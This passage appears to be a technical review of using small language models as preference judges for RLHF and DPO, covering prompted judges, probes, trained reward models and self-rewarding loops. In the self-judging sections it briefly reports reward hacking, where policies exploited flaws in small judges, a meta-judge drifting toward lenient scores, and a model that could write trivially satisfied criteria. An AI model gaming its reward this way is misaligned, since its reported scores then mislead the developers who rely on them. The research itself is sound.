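The two smallest judges score at chance on every dataset, even Nectar, where the 14B model labels nine pairs in ten correctly. A judge that always picks the same position would score about 50% on pairs in random order, so extreme position bias could explain these scores. An automated search for better prompts changed the 0.6B model's scores by at most 0.2 points.

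The HH-RLHF column is harder to interpret. Its labels come from crowdworkers with subjective and often conflicting views, and Galatolo and Beloucif put the agreement between annotators at about 63%. The labels in the other two datasets come from GPT-4, which may be easier for other language models to match. Still, a prompted judge can do better than chance on HH-RLHF. PaLM 2 Large reached 67–72% on the dataset's helpfulness and harmlessness pairs, and Mukherjee and Sitaram's 50 judges averaged 58.2% with each pair judged in both orders. The 14B model's 47.2% is probably due partly to the prompt or set-up.

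Judges are even less accurate on harder recent tests. Averaged across all sizes, Mukherjee and Sitaram's judges scored 62.0% on RewardBench 2 when they saw each pair in one order and 68.4% when they saw it in both. On JudgeBench, which pairs correct and incorrect answers to difficult questions, they scored 51.6% and 54.5%. The weakest quarter of the judges averaged 50% across the eight tests with one order.

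### Using the full set of probabilities

A prompted judge can also score each response separately, say from 1 to 9, which avoids position bias because the judge never sees two responses at once. The usual approach takes the most likely score as the verdict and throws the other probabilities away. Imagine that a judge assigns these probabilities to three scores:

| | 6 | 7 | 8 | Average score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
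| Response A | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.4 | 7.3 |
| Response B | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.1 | 6.7 |

The most likely score is 7 for both, which makes a tie. The probability-weighted average favours A.

*Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution* (Wang, Zhang and Choi, 2025) compared using a judge's most likely score with using the average of its score distribution. It tested GPT-4o and three judges with 7 or 8 billion parameters, and the average was more accurate in 92 of 120 comparisons. When Llama 3.1 8B scored responses separately on the original RewardBench, an easier predecessor of RewardBench 2, its accuracy was 72.2% with the most likely score and 79.3% with the average. Almost all of this gain came from the 35% of pairs whose most likely scores were tied. The average picked the right response in 69% of those pairs.

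Asking the judge to explain its reasoning before scoring undid most of the gain: the same model's accuracy with the average score was 72.7%. After writing a justification, the model tends to put most of its probability on one score, and the spread of its probabilities shrinks (from a standard deviation of 0.101 to 0.060, with scores rescaled to run from 0 to 1).

By contrast, reasoning usually helped when the smaller judges compared two responses directly and named the better one. Prometheus 2 7B, a model fine-tuned for judging, was right on 75.4% of MT-Bench pairs with reasoning and 33.4% without it. But it did better, at 81.6%, when it scored the responses separately without reasoning. On RewardBench, Llama 3.1 8B also did better with separate scores (79.3%) than with direct comparison (74.2% at best), while GPT-4o did slightly better with direct comparison (90.5% against 88.0%). For a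 prompted judge with about 7 or 8 billion parameters, separate scoring with no reasoning and a weighted average seems a sensible default. Wang and colleagues didn't test models with 1 billion parameters or fewer, so it may not help those.

### Training the judge to output a score

If human labels are available, one can fine-tune a small model on them to act as a judge. In *When Weak LLMs Speak with Confidence, Preference Alignment Gets Stronger*, Afzali, Jeon and Brbić (2026) trained a small reward model, which gives each response a single score, on human-labelled pairs. They then scored both responses in each new pair and labelled the higher-scoring one as preferred.

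Scoring each response separately takes one pass per response, and the order of the responses can't affect the scores. Applying the sigmoid function to the difference between two responses' scores gives a soft label.

Lee and colleagues' results show how much this training can add. For their comparison with RLHF, they fine-tuned PaLM 2 Extra-Small on human labels as a reward model, and it agreed with people on 79.3% of held-out summary pairs. With prompting alone, the same small model agreed on 62.7% and the large model on 78.0%. The figures come from different sets of pairs, so the 1.3-point lead over the large model may not mean much, but the gap of nearly 17 points between the two uses of Extra-Small is too large to dismiss.

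Size also seems to matter less after such training. Afzali and colleagues trained judges from the Qwen 2.5 family and measured agreement with human labels on harmlessness, helpfulness and summaries. The averages were:

| Judge size | 0.5B | 1.5B | 3B | 7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average agreement (%) | 62.5 | 63.9 | 64.5 | 65.7 |

A judge 14 times as large gained only 3.2 points, and some of that gain could be noise because each figure comes from a single run. In another experiment, what appears to be the same OPT-125M judge agreed with people on 63.8% of HH-RLHF pairs in one table and 61.9% in another.

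Increasing the number of labels beyond 30% of the HH-RLHF data had a similarly modest effect. OPT-125M averaged 60.4% agreement when it learned from 10% of the data, 64.8% with 30%, and 64.9% with 50%. For the combined helpfulness and harmlessness data, 30% is about 21,000 pairs. That is a lot of labelling for a new task, though none is needed when a suitable public dataset exists.

None of these judges comes close to the fine-tuned PaLM 2 Extra-Small on summaries. The 7B Qwen judge agreed with people on only 62.9% of summary pairs, though both papers used summaries of Reddit posts from the same source. The papers differ in their models, training data and test pairs, so it's hard to say what causes the gap. A developer would be wise to hold back some human labels and test the judge on them.

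### Comparing implicit rewards

Tao and Li trained their judges with SFT and then DPO, and labelled pairs by comparing the judges' implicit rewards for the two responses. This method requires no change to the model's architecture. It needs the same kind of human labels as the scalar method but two stages of training. Labelling also takes four forward passes per pair, because both the judge and its reference model must process both responses.

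Afzali and colleagues compared a scalar judge with an implicit-reward judge on the same human labels. With OPT-125M, the scalar judge matched the human labels on 63.8% of HH-RLHF pairs and the implicit-reward judge on 52.1%. With Qwen 2.5 0.5B, the figures were 63.2% and 52.6%. Training took 2,450 seconds for the scalar judge and 4,978 seconds for the implicit-reward judge, which was trained with SFT plus DPO.

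This may be partly because DPO does more than a judge requires. It trains the model to generate text and penalizes departures from the reference model, while the scalar loss only trains the model to rank responses.

However, the main text describes ranking responses by their raw likelihood under the DPO-trained model, while an appendix gives the correct formula, which divides that likelihood by the reference model's. The two methods can produce quite different labels. If each token has a probability of 0.5, a 20-token response has a log-likelihood of about −14 and a 40-token response about −28, so raw likelihood strongly favours short responses. Dividing by the reference model's likelihood removes most of that effect. If Afzali and colleagues used raw likelihoods for this test, 52.1% understates how well implicit rewards can perform.

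A 13B policy trained on the implicit-reward labels did about as well in tests as one trained on human labels, which is another reason to doubt that the labels were barely better than chance. A scalar output is still the better default for a new judge because it's simpler and faster, whatever the true gap in accuracy. Implicit rewards make more sense when a DPO-trained model and its reference copy are already available.

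### Reading the judge's activations

A small model may contain information about which response is better without using it in its answer. *Activations* are the numbers that a network's layers compute as it processes text, and a *linear probe* is a simple classifier that takes them as input. Training the probe doesn't change the model.

Galatolo and Beloucif trained probes on 500 labelled pairs. They ran a model on each prompt with one response attached, saved the last token's activations from three layers just past the middle of the network, and trained the probe to tell preferred responses from rejected ones. To label a new pair, they picked the response with the higher probe output. Training the probe took under a minute on one GPU. Labelling 50,000 pairs as a separate step added about 70% to preference training time, although most of that can be avoided when the policy and the judge are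 the same model.

When prompted, Qwen 3 0.6B was at chance on all three datasets. The probe, trained on 500 labels, was right on 57.7% of HH-RLHF pairs, 75.3% of Nectar pairs and 62.1% of UltraFeedback pairs. A classifier fine-tuned on the same labels was right on 56.5%, 85.5% and 57.2%. So the model had relevant information that prompting did not elicit, and a few hundred labels were enough to extract some of it.

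Galatolo and Beloucif also looked at PRISM, a dataset of preferences from people in many countries. In the pretrained version of Llama 3.2 1B, activations for preferred and rejected responses had clearly different averages. In the preference-trained version, the difference was much smaller or absent. The evidence is thin, but it is a reason to try starting from a pretrained model when the target group's preferences differ from those developers usually train on.

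Probes can also learn shortcuts. Mukherjee and Sitaram trained probes for their 50 judges and measured how well response length alone predicted the right label on each test.

| Test | Prompted, both orders | Probe | Length alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| RewardBench 2 | 68.4 | 90.7 | 96 |
| LLMBar, adversarial | 45.6 | 84.6 | 80 |
| MT-Bench | 69.7 | 75.6 | 62 |
| JudgeBench | 54.5 | 54.8 | 52 |
| HH-RLHF | 58.2 | 55.5 | 49 |

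The probe helped most where length predicted the answer. On RewardBench 2 it did worse than length alone, so its 90.7% is weak evidence that the judges can recognise quality. On JudgeBench it added almost nothing, and on HH-RLHF it did worse than averaging over both orders.

Length explains only part of the probe's accuracy. On LLMBar, Mukherjee and Sitaram removed the influence of length and other surface features before training the probe, and it still scored 68.6%, compared with 50.7% for a probe trained on shuffled labels. But fine-tuning did better when they gave several methods the same 256 labels. Across those experiments, the judges' own verdicts averaged 55.0%, the probe 63.4%, and LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that trains a small set of added weights, 72.4%.

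Applying a probe to a different benchmark without new labels lowered accuracy by 29 points. A probe therefore has to be trained on human labels for the same kind of pairs it will later label. If the policy's responses change in length or style during training, the developer may need to collect new human labels.

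## When the judge is the same size as the policy, or is the policy

Lee and colleagues trained a policy on labels from PaLM 2 Extra-Small and kept the rest of the RLAIF procedure unchanged, so the judge, the reward model and the policy were all the same size. The judge's label agreement on summaries was about 15 points below PaLM 2 Large's. Human evaluators preferred the resulting policy's summaries to the SFT model's 68% of the time. The rate was 71% with labels from PaLM 2 Large, but the difference is not statistically significant (p = 0.07).

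Part of the reason may be that many of Extra-Small's bad labels were weak. Its position bias left many soft labels near 0.5, which train the reward model to score the two summaries about equally. The reward model also learned from the full training set, and random errors tend to cancel out over that many pairs.

The two win rates don't establish that the policies are equally good, though. The main results compare each policy with the SFT model, which both beat comfortably, but not with each other. If win rates followed the Bradley–Terry model, a policy that beat the SFT model 71% of the time would beat one that did so 68% of the time in 53.5% of direct comparisons. Win rates don't always follow that model, since the RLHF policy beat the SFT model 73% of the time but only tied with the RLAIF policy head to head. The p-value of 0.07 is also weak evidence of equality, because a real difference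 of 3 points could easily produce it.

### Using the judge's score as the reward

*Direct RLAIF* is Lee and colleagues' variant without a reward model. The judge rates each new response from 1 to 10, and the reward is the probability-weighted average of the scores:

$$s(y \mid x) = \sum_{i=1}^{10} i \, P(i \mid y, x)$$

$P(i \mid y, x)$ is the judge's rescaled probability for score $i$. A final step maps the average onto a range from −1 to 1, where 7.1 becomes about 0.36 if the mapping is linear.

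Extra-Small was the judge in these experiments. The table gives the win rates, all from human evaluators.

| Comparison | Summaries | Helpfulness |
|---|---|---|
| RLAIF with the large judge vs SFT | 71% | 63% |
| Same-size RLAIF vs SFT | 68% | – |
| Direct RLAIF vs SFT | 74% | 66% |
| Direct RLAIF vs same-size RLAIF | 60% | – |

The last row is a head-to-head test, and its result differs significantly from 50%. The result is slightly higher than the 57% that Bradley–Terry predicts from 74% and 68%, so the indirect comparison would have understated the difference here.

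For the helpfulness task, the judge and the starting policy were the same checkpoint, so the policy improved using only its own ratings and a prompt that explained how to rate. For summarization, they were the same size but had different weights, because only the policy had been fine-tuned on Reddit summaries.

Lee and colleagues suggest two reasons why direct RLAIF did better. It doesn't train a reward model to copy the judge, so nothing is lost in the copying, and the judge doesn't become outdated the way a reward model trained on the initial policy's responses does. A third reason may be that rating one response at a time avoids Extra-Small's strong position bias.

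### The self-rewarding loop

The judge in direct RLAIF stays fixed while the policy improves. In *Self-Rewarding Language Models*, Yuan, Pang and colleagues (2024) instead trained Llama 2 70B in rounds, using the improved policy from each round as the judge for the next.

They began with SFT on 3,200 human-written answers and 1,630 examples of judging. Each judging example contained a response, a short justification and a score out of 5. A fine-tuned copy of Llama 2 wrote the justifications and scores, and the researchers kept only those that ranked the responses in the same order as human annotators had. Each round then went as follows:

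1. Collect new prompts, which a fixed Llama 2 chat model wrote.
2. Sample four responses to each prompt from the current model.
3. Have the same model score every response from 0 to 5 against written criteria, three times, and average the scores.
4. Pair the highest-scoring response with the lowest-scoring one, unless they tie.
5. Run DPO on the pairs, and use the new model as both policy and judge in the next round.

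The first round produced 3,964 pairs and the second 6,942.

| | After SFT | After round 1 | After round 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Win rate against GPT-4 Turbo, judged by GPT-4 | 9.9% | 15.4% | 20.4% |
| Agreement with human rankings | 78.7% | 80.4% | 81.7% |
| Average response length | 1,092 | 1,552 | 2,552 |

Longer responses probably account for some of the rise in win rate, because judges tend to favour them. In blind comparisons on 50 prompts, the researchers themselves ranked the three models in the same order, but people can favour long answers too.

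The model improved as a judge more because of human labels than because of the loop. After SFT without the 1,630 judging examples, its agreement with human rankings was 65.1%. Adding the examples raised agreement by more than 13 points, and the loop's two rounds raised it by another 3. The test set had only 541 examples, so some of those 3 points could be noise.

Gains were also uneven across subjects. On MT-Bench, a test that GPT-4 marks out of 10, scores rose from 3.83 to 4.17 for maths, coding and reasoning, and from 8.55 to 9.10 for the other categories. Accuracy on Natural Questions, a test of factual knowledge, fell from 35.5% to 31.9%. Yuan and colleagues think the loop mainly helps a model make better use of its existing knowledge, and they expected the improvement to level off.

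### Training the judge as well

*Meta-Rewarding Language Models* (2024) starts from Llama-3-8B-Instruct and adds a step missing from that loop, which trains the model to judge. The model writes eleven verdicts on each response, and the response's score is their average. For each prompt, the researchers take the response whose eleven scores differ most. They then have the model, acting as a "meta-judge", compare those verdicts in pairs and pick the more accurate one. They pair the best verdict with the worst and use DPO to train the model on these pairs along with the ordinary pairs of responses.

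The researchers ran four rounds but trained the judging skill only in the first two. The table shows win rates against GPT-4 Turbo on AlpacaEval 2, judged by GPT-4 and adjusted for response length.

| | Self-rewarding | Meta-rewarding |
|---|---|---|
| Before the loop | 25.5% | 25.5% |
| Round 1 | 26.9% | 27.9% |
| Round 2 | 30.4% | 32.7% |
| Round 3 | 34.9% | 35.5% |
| Round 4 | 35.5% | 39.4% |

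Both loops clearly improved the policy. The evidence that the meta-judge helped is weaker, because its advantage was uneven, going from 0.9 points to 2.3, then 0.6, then 4.0. On Arena-Hard, a set of harder prompts, the final scores were 29.1% with the meta-judge and 27.3% without it, each with a margin of error of about 2 points.

The model's accuracy as a judge is more surprising. The researchers took 170 pairs of responses from the original Llama model on which GPT-4 gave the same verdict whichever response came first. The judge agreed with GPT-4 on 51.5% of these pairs before meta-rewarding, which is close to guessing, and on 57.4% after four rounds.

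A judge like this could still improve the policy because each training pair was the highest- and lowest-scoring of seven responses, with a small adjustment for length, rather than a random pair. On pairs it selected this way, the judge agreed with GPT-4 61.7% of the time before the loop, counting ties as half. After four rounds, the figure was 64.5% when the loop included the meta-judge and 64.4% when it didn't.

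The researchers also tried replacing the 8B model's verdicts on responses with scores from Starling-RM-34B, a reward model about four times as large. After one round, the policy's win rate was 24.6%, compared with 27.9% when it used its own verdicts. They suspect the larger model's bias toward long responses caused the lower win rate.

### Why a model can learn from its own verdicts

A model that judges its own responses has no source of new facts, but recognising a good response is often easier than writing one. For example, a model may leave the main point out of a summary it writes, yet still identify which of two summaries includes that point when given both and the original post.

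The judge doesn't have to be very accurate. Suppose a policy writes a good response 40% of the time. In 48% of random pairs of its responses, one is good and the other bad. If the judge picks the good one in 65% of those pairs, then 47% of all chosen responses are good, compared with 33% of rejected ones. DPO on these pairs makes good responses more frequent. If the judge guessed at random, both figures would be 40% and training on the pairs wouldn't favor good responses.

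*Reinforcing Chain-of-Thought Reasoning with Self-Evolving Rubrics* (2026) includes a control that tests whether almost any further training would produce gains like these. The model writes its own criteria for good reasoning, and the researchers reward it only for meeting them, without checking its final answers. Its reasoning improved steadily. When they replaced the rewards with random numbers between 0 and 1, it didn't improve, and its performance suddenly dropped around step 200.

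A model can even become more accurate without judging anything in the usual sense. Fu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Why Self-Rewarding Works*, study a simplified loop in which the reward for a response is the log of the probability that the model already gives it. Putting this reward into the formula for the optimal policy gives

$$\pi_{t+1}(y \mid x) \;\propto\; \pi_t(y \mid x)\, e^{\log \pi_t(y \mid x)/\beta} \;=\; \pi_t(y \mid x)^{\,1 + 1/\beta}$$

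With $\beta = 1$, each round squares the probabilities and rescales them. If the model gives a question's three possible answers probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, these become 0.66, 0.24 and 0.11 after one round, and 0.87, 0.11 and 0.02 after two. The model's accuracy on this question therefore rises from 50% to 87% if the first answer is correct, but falls from 30% to 11% if the second is. Over many questions, the loop helps when the model's most likely answer is usually correct.

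Fu and colleagues count a round as a failure on a prompt if the model ends up giving its own likeliest response a probability of one half or less. In the worst case, the failure rate of a single round is at least on the order of

$$\sqrt{\frac{\kappa_0 \log |\Pi|}{n}}$$

Here $n$ is the number of samples, $|\Pi|$ is the number of models training could produce, and $\kappa_0$ is the average of 1 divided by the probability of the starting model's most likely response. For long responses, $\kappa_0$ can be very large. If no token in a 100-token response has a probability above 0.9, the whole response's probability is at most 0.00003, and $\kappa_0$ is above 37,000.

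Further rounds help because the influence of $\kappa_0$ shrinks exponentially with their number, which explains how a loop can recover from an uncertain start. However, the definition of failure doesn't depend on correctness, so a model that has become certain of a wrong answer counts as a success.

### Scores and responses that grow alike

Self-rewarding loops need some responses to score higher than others, and the differences tend to shrink. In the meta-rewarding experiment, the judge's average score rose from 4.1 to more than 4.7 out of 5 over the first two rounds. The judge had become more lenient, since the responses it was scoring came from the original Llama model both times and hadn't improved.

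The meta-judge was probably responsible. It preferred the verdict with the higher score 63% of the time in the first round and 98% in the second, so training on its choices rewarded the judge for giving high scores. The meta-judge also increasingly preferred whichever verdict came first, which the researchers say held back further progress.

Policies can also reach the top of a fixed judge's scale. In *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (2026), policies eventually earned almost the maximum reward from judges built on Qwen3-4B and Qwen3-8B. When the judges reasoned before scoring, the policies' scores from a much larger gold judge also kept rising. Policies trained with judges that didn't reason showed severe reward hacking, meaning they raised their reward by exploiting the judge's flaws.

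The chosen and rejected responses also become more alike. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Temporal Self-Rewarding Language Models*, ran four rounds of self-rewarding with Llama 3.1 8B and had GPT-4o-mini score both responses. The gap between the scores shrank to a ninth of its original size. When the two responses are nearly identical, DPO's push toward one mostly cancels its push away from the other, and the model stops learning.

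Their remedy takes the two responses from different points in training:

1. The current model and the original SFT model each write seven responses, and the current model scores them all. The best response from the current model is the chosen one. The rejected one is the lowest-scoring of the fourteen.
2. DPO on these pairs produces a temporary "future" model.
3. The future model writes seven more responses. If the best of them outscores the chosen response, it takes its place.
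4. DPO on the updated pairs, starting again from the current model, completes the round.

After two such rounds, which take about as much compute as four ordinary ones, Llama 3.1 8B won 29.4% of comparisons on AlpacaEval 2, compared with 19.7% for plain self-rewarding. Like delta learning, the method relies on a clear difference in quality, and it may share the drawback that the policy learns to distinguish old responses from new ones by style.

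### Responses that grow longer

Responses in Yuan and colleagues' loop more than doubled in length over two rounds. If the judge slightly favours long responses, the policy learns to write longer ones, and the next round starts from that policy.

*Meta-Rewarding Language Models* limits growth in response length through how it selects preference pairs. It treats responses with scores near the top as equally good and chooses the shortest of them, and it rejects the longest of those near the bottom. A parameter $\rho$ sets the width of these bands. If scores run from 3 to 5 and $\rho$ is 0.1, the shortest response that scores 4.8 or more is chosen, and the longest that scores 3.2 or less is rejected.

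In the fourth round of self-rewarding, raising $\rho$ from 0 to 0.3 cut the average response from 2,063 to 1,806 characters. The unadjusted win rate fell from 36.1% to 32.0%, while the length-adjusted win rate rose from 34.7% to 35.8%. Length alone can therefore change an unadjusted win rate by 4 points, which is more than most of these loops gain in a round.

### Errors that the next round confirms

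When the policy is also the judge, training on a wrong label can make it more likely both to give worse responses and to prefer such responses the next time it judges. Wang, He and colleagues (2024) found in *CREAM* that this can ruin a weak model.

The models were versions of Llama 2 and Llama 3 with around 7 billion parameters. Prompted scoring failed at this size, with performance falling in the first round, so the models ranked their own responses by implicit reward. The table shows average accuracy on five sets of science, commonsense and maths questions.

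| | Self-rewarding | CREAM | Outside reward model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 after SFT | 80.2 | 80.2 | 80.2 |
| Llama 3 after round 1 | 81.0 | 81.7 | 83.1 |
| Llama 3 after round 2 | 80.7 | 83.4 | 82.1 |
| Llama 2 after SFT | 49.4 | 49.4 | 49.4 |
| Llama 2 after round 1 | 48.0 | 48.8 | 58.9 |
| Llama 2 after round 2 | 40.1 | 50.5 | 59.4 |

Plain self-rewarding barely helped Llama 3 and cost Llama 2 more than 9 points. CREAM, their modified loop, compares the judge with its own previous version. The model samples five responses to each prompt, and the current and previous versions both rank them. The consistency rate $C$ is the share of response pairs that the two versions put in the same order, averaged over all prompts. The loss then mixes the label with its reverse:

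$$C \, \mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{DPO}}(y_w, y_l) + (1 - C)\, \mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{DPO}}(y_l, y_w)$$

If $C$ is 0.8, the loss is lowest when the policy's implicit rewards give the chosen response an 80% chance of winning. Pushing the two responses further apart than that raises the loss. If $C$ is 0.5, the labels have no influence. In the plain loop with Llama 3, consistency after the first round was 0.39, below the average for two unrelated rankings. With CREAM it was 0.73, then 0.92.

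Softening the labels by a fixed amount prevented most of the damage to Llama 2, which finished at 50.0. Measuring the consistency mattered more for Llama 3, since it finished at 81.3 with fixed softening. Neither approach can detect a mistake that both versions of the judge make, such as always preferring the longer response, because the judge is still perfectly consistent.

The last column uses a separate reward model, which also had access to the correct answers. It raised Llama 2's score by 10 points, compared with about 1 for CREAM, but CREAM finished slightly ahead on Llama 3. Llama 2 started far behind Llama 3 on these questions, so it seems that a model needs some ability at a task before its own verdicts are worth training on.

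### Self-judging in later systems

Several later methods change how the model judges. *Process-based Self-Rewarding Language Models* (2025) has the model judge mathematical reasoning, where the original loop gained little, one step at a time. *Self-Consistency of the Internal Reward Models Improves Self-Rewarding Language Models* (2025) tries to increase agreement between the different ways one model can score a response.

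In *Think-with-Rubrics* (2026), the model writes criteria for a good answer before answering, and is rewarded partly for meeting them. The researchers point out that the model could exploit this by writing a few criteria that any answer would meet. Even so, a policy whose reward for content came only from its own criteria averaged 57.2 on their tests, compared with 54.0 for one trained on reference criteria.

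At least one developer has used self-judging with a very large model. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K2*, the announcement of a trillion-parameter model, describes K2 acting as its own critic on tasks whose answers can't be checked automatically, such as writing a research report. Nain's summary of the method, also titled *Kimi K2*, adds that the developers first trained the critic with SFT on public and in-house preference data. The critic then compared K2's responses in pairs, using several sets of criteria, some of them from human annotators.

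In maths and coding, K2's rewards came from known solutions and unit tests rather than its own judgments, according to the news article *Born To Be Agentic*. This makes sense given how little Yuan and colleagues' loop improved performance in maths. We can't infer from K2's overall performance how much the self-judging contributed, because it was one part of a much longer training process.

*Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models* (2026) tests same-size judging in a more controlled way, with a judge and a policy that each have 4 billion parameters. It compares an off-the-shelf judge with one trained for the job, and rates the resulting policies on an Elo scale, as in chess. When the judges answered without reasoning, the policy peaked at 961 with the trained judge and at 476 with the off-the-shelf one.

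When the judges reasoned first, the trained judge's policy peaked at 803 but fell to 501 by step 460. The untrained judge's policy scored 542 at the same step. In a separate experiment with checkpoints of the reasoning judge, the most accurate checkpoint on a fixed test did not necessarily produce the best policy. Someone choosing between judges of this size would do better to train a short trial policy with each and track its quality with a separate judge, in order to stop before the decline.

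## When the judge is ten to a hundred times smaller

Tao and Li's main judge, OPT-125M, labelled pairs for OPT policies with 1.3 to 13 billion parameters, the largest about 100 times its size. They trained the judge on the human labels for half of HH-RLHF, then used it to relabel the other half, about 50,000 pairs. At each policy size, they trained one policy on the judge's labels and another on the crowdworkers' labels for the same pairs. They repeated the experiment on TL;DR, a dataset of human comparisons between short summaries of Reddit posts.

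The table shows the gold reward of each policy. The two datasets have different gold models, so scores are comparable only within a dataset.

| Policy | HH-RLHF, judge's labels | HH-RLHF, human labels | TL;DR, judge's labels | TL;DR, human labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OPT-1.3B | 4.84 | 4.63 | 3.29 | 2.71 |
| OPT-2.7B | 5.59 | 5.39 | 3.76 | 3.45 |
| OPT-6.7B | 6.65 | 6.19 | 4.03 | 3.83 |
| OPT-13B | 6.91 | 6.69 | 4.42 | 4.17 |

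Policies trained on the judge's labels scored higher than those trained on human labels in all eight comparisons. The same was true for the three 7B policies from other model families, by margins of 0.21 to 0.71. When Tao and Li rescored the OPT policies on HH-RLHF with two other gold models, the policies trained on the judge's labels scored higher in seven of eight cases. Labels from two other small judges, GPT-Neo-125M and Pythia-160M, roughly matched or beat the human labels.

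These comparisons aren't independent, because most of them use one judge's labels on one split of the data. Tao and Li repeated the OPT-1.3B comparison with five other random splits. The averages were 4.81 for the judge's labels and 4.67 for the human labels, with variances of 0.12 and 0.14. With variances that large, single runs typically differ from their average by about 0.35, so chance could easily produce the 0.14 gap between the two averages. GPT-4's comparison of the finished policies was also too small to show which labels were better. The results are good evidence that the two sets of labels work about equally well here, but only weak evidence that the judge's are better.

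The judge's labels worked nearly as well as human labels even when the judge learned from far fewer than half of the human labels. When it learned from 1/16 of them, the OPT-1.3B policy scored 4.31 with the judge's labels and 4.37 with human labels. With 1/8, the scores were 4.72 and 4.74.

In this test, the policy trained on about 94,000 human labels scored 4.37, while the one trained on 50,000 scored 4.63. The first had more labels because fewer pairs went to the judge. Extra human labels shouldn't make a policy worse, so either chance differences between runs are about this large, or longer training carried the policy past its peak in gold reward.

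### Larger judges for the same policy

Tao and Li's comparison of four judges, all labelling pairs for OPT-1.3B, gave these scores.

| Source of labels | Gold reward of the policy |
|---|---|
| Crowdworkers | 4.63 |
| OPT-125M | 4.84 |
| OPT-1.3B | 4.78 |
| Llama-3-8B | 4.91 |
| GPT-4, prompted only | 4.52 |

The scores differ by at most 0.39, and each seems to come from a single run, so they don't support a ranking of the judges. The last row doesn't show that GPT-4 is the worst judge. With only a written prompt, it nearly matched the crowdworkers.

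The test also used only the smallest policy. A 1.3B model may be unable to use the finer distinctions in a better judge's labels, in which case a larger policy would benefit more from a larger judge.

The judge's training method made no visible difference. The policy scored 4.86 when the judge was a version of OPT-125M with a scalar output, trained as an ordinary reward model, and 4.84 when the judge was the DPO-trained version.

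### Agreeing with people 61% of the time

OPT-125M's labels matched the crowdworkers' on 60.6% of the pairs, compared with the 50% expected from random labels. Galatolo and Beloucif estimate that the crowdworkers agree with each other only about 63% of the time, which may help explain why the policies performed about equally well.

A rough calculation shows what these two figures could mean. Suppose every pair has a right answer, and each annotator finds it with probability $a$, independently of the others. Two annotators agree when both are right or both are wrong, so

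$$a^2 + (1-a)^2 = 0.63$$

which gives $a \approx 0.75$. If the judge is right with probability $j$, its agreement with an annotator is

$$j\,a + (1-j)(1-a) = 0.606$$

and $j$ comes to about 0.71. On these assumptions the judge is only 4 or 5 points less accurate than a crowdworker, and it is the one in the right in 44% of their disagreements.

Tao and Li measured something close to that last quantity. When the judge and the crowdworkers disagreed, the gold model scored the judge's choice higher in 44.3% of pairs, and GPT-4 preferred it in 46%. The close match with the calculation is partly luck. The gold model also makes mistakes, which would push its figure toward 50%, and the judge's and crowdworkers' errors are surely not independent, because some pairs are harder for everyone. Still, all of these numbers are consistent with the human labels being nearly as noisy as the judge's.

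In one disagreement, the prompt asks which vegetables offer the most health benefits. The judge preferred a response that names kale, broccoli, cauliflower and cabbage, while the crowdworker preferred one that only asks whether the user means health benefits or nutrients. The gold scores were 6.82 and 3.25, respectively.

Most disagreements are less clear-cut. To find out how close the two responses in a pair were, Tao and Li asked GPT-4 ten times which was better and recorded how often it gave its more common answer. The average was 84% on 100 pairs where the judge and the crowdworkers agreed, and 66% on 100 pairs where they disagreed. Ten coin flips would average 62%, because this measure counts whichever side comes up more often. GPT-4's answers on the disputed pairs were therefore only slightly more consistent than coin flips.

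Tao and Li conclude from this noise that accuracy at predicting human choices is a questionable measure. But a gold reward model is also trained on preference labels, so using one doesn't entirely avoid the problem.

### Training only on the disagreements

Tao and Li next split the relabelled pairs by whether the judge agreed with the crowdworkers, and trained an OPT-1.3B policy on each part. The table's middle columns give the average gold reward of the responses in the training pairs, and the last column gives the trained policy's.

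| Training pairs | Chosen responses | Rejected responses | Trained policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| All, human labels | 5.77 | 4.23 | 4.63 |
| All, judge's labels | 5.63 | 4.39 | 4.84 |
| Agreements only | 5.93 | 3.66 | 4.78 |
| Disagreements only, judge's labels | 5.17 | 5.53 | 4.01 |

Before any fine-tuning, OPT-1.3B scored about 2.2.

The first two rows count slightly against the claim that the judge's labels are better. By the gold model's scores, the crowdworkers chose slightly better responses than the judge did, but the policy trained on the crowdworkers' labels did no better.

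The result in the last row is much stranger. Every label in that set contradicts a person's judgment, and the gold model scores the response marked as better slightly lower on average. Yet a policy trained only on this set still gained 1.8 points, more than two-thirds of the gain from the full set.

One explanation is that much of the gain depends little on the labels. The policy goes through SFT on the chosen responses before DPO begins. Responses in HH-RLHF, chosen and rejected together, score about 5.0 on average, more than double the untuned model's 2.2. An untuned model that learns to imitate almost any of them should improve, because it starts answering in the form of a helpful dialogue. If that accounts for most of the improvement, both policies would have got it from the same pool of responses, and the near-tie between judge and crowdworkers is only weak evidence that their labels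 are equally good.

A direct check would be to score a policy after SFT and before DPO. Tao and Li don't report that score, but two of their other experiments help.

One experiment skipped SFT and ran DPO on the untuned model. The policy scored 3.83 with the judge's labels and 3.77 with human labels. DPO alone added about 1.6 points over the untuned model, and running SFT first added about 1 more.

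### What random errors did

In the more informative experiment, which is in an appendix, Tao and Li reversed a random 39.4% of the human labels and trained OPT-1.3B on the resulting set. These labels match the crowdworkers' as often as the judge's do. Tao and Li also trained separate policies on the intact labels and on the reversed ones.

| Labels | Agreement with people | Gold reward |
|---|---|---|
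| Judge's, all pairs | 60.6% | 4.84 |
| Human, 39.4% reversed at random | 60.6% | 3.91 |
| The intact human labels only | 100% | 4.57 |
| The reversed human labels only | 0% | 1.53 |
| Judge's, disagreements only | 0% | 4.01 |

The policy trained only on reversed labels ended up worse than the untuned model. These runs probably included the usual SFT stage. If they did, imitation alone can't explain the results, because the harm from reversed labels outweighed any gain from imitation.

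One can use these rows to estimate how much SFT contributes. Suppose SFT adds $s$ to the untuned model's 2.22, correct labels add a further $d$, and reversed labels subtract the same $d$. Then

$$2.22 + s + d = 4.57, \qquad 2.22 + s - d = 1.53$$

so $s$ is about 0.8 and $d$ about 1.5. This is crude. DPO needn't do as much harm with wrong labels as it does good with right ones, and the same arithmetic predicts 3.4 for the randomly corrupted set, which actually reached 3.91. To match that score, $s$ would have to be about 1.4. Together with the runs that skipped SFT, these estimates put the contribution of imitation at somewhere between a third and a half of the total gain of 2.6. The confound is real, but the labels matter too.

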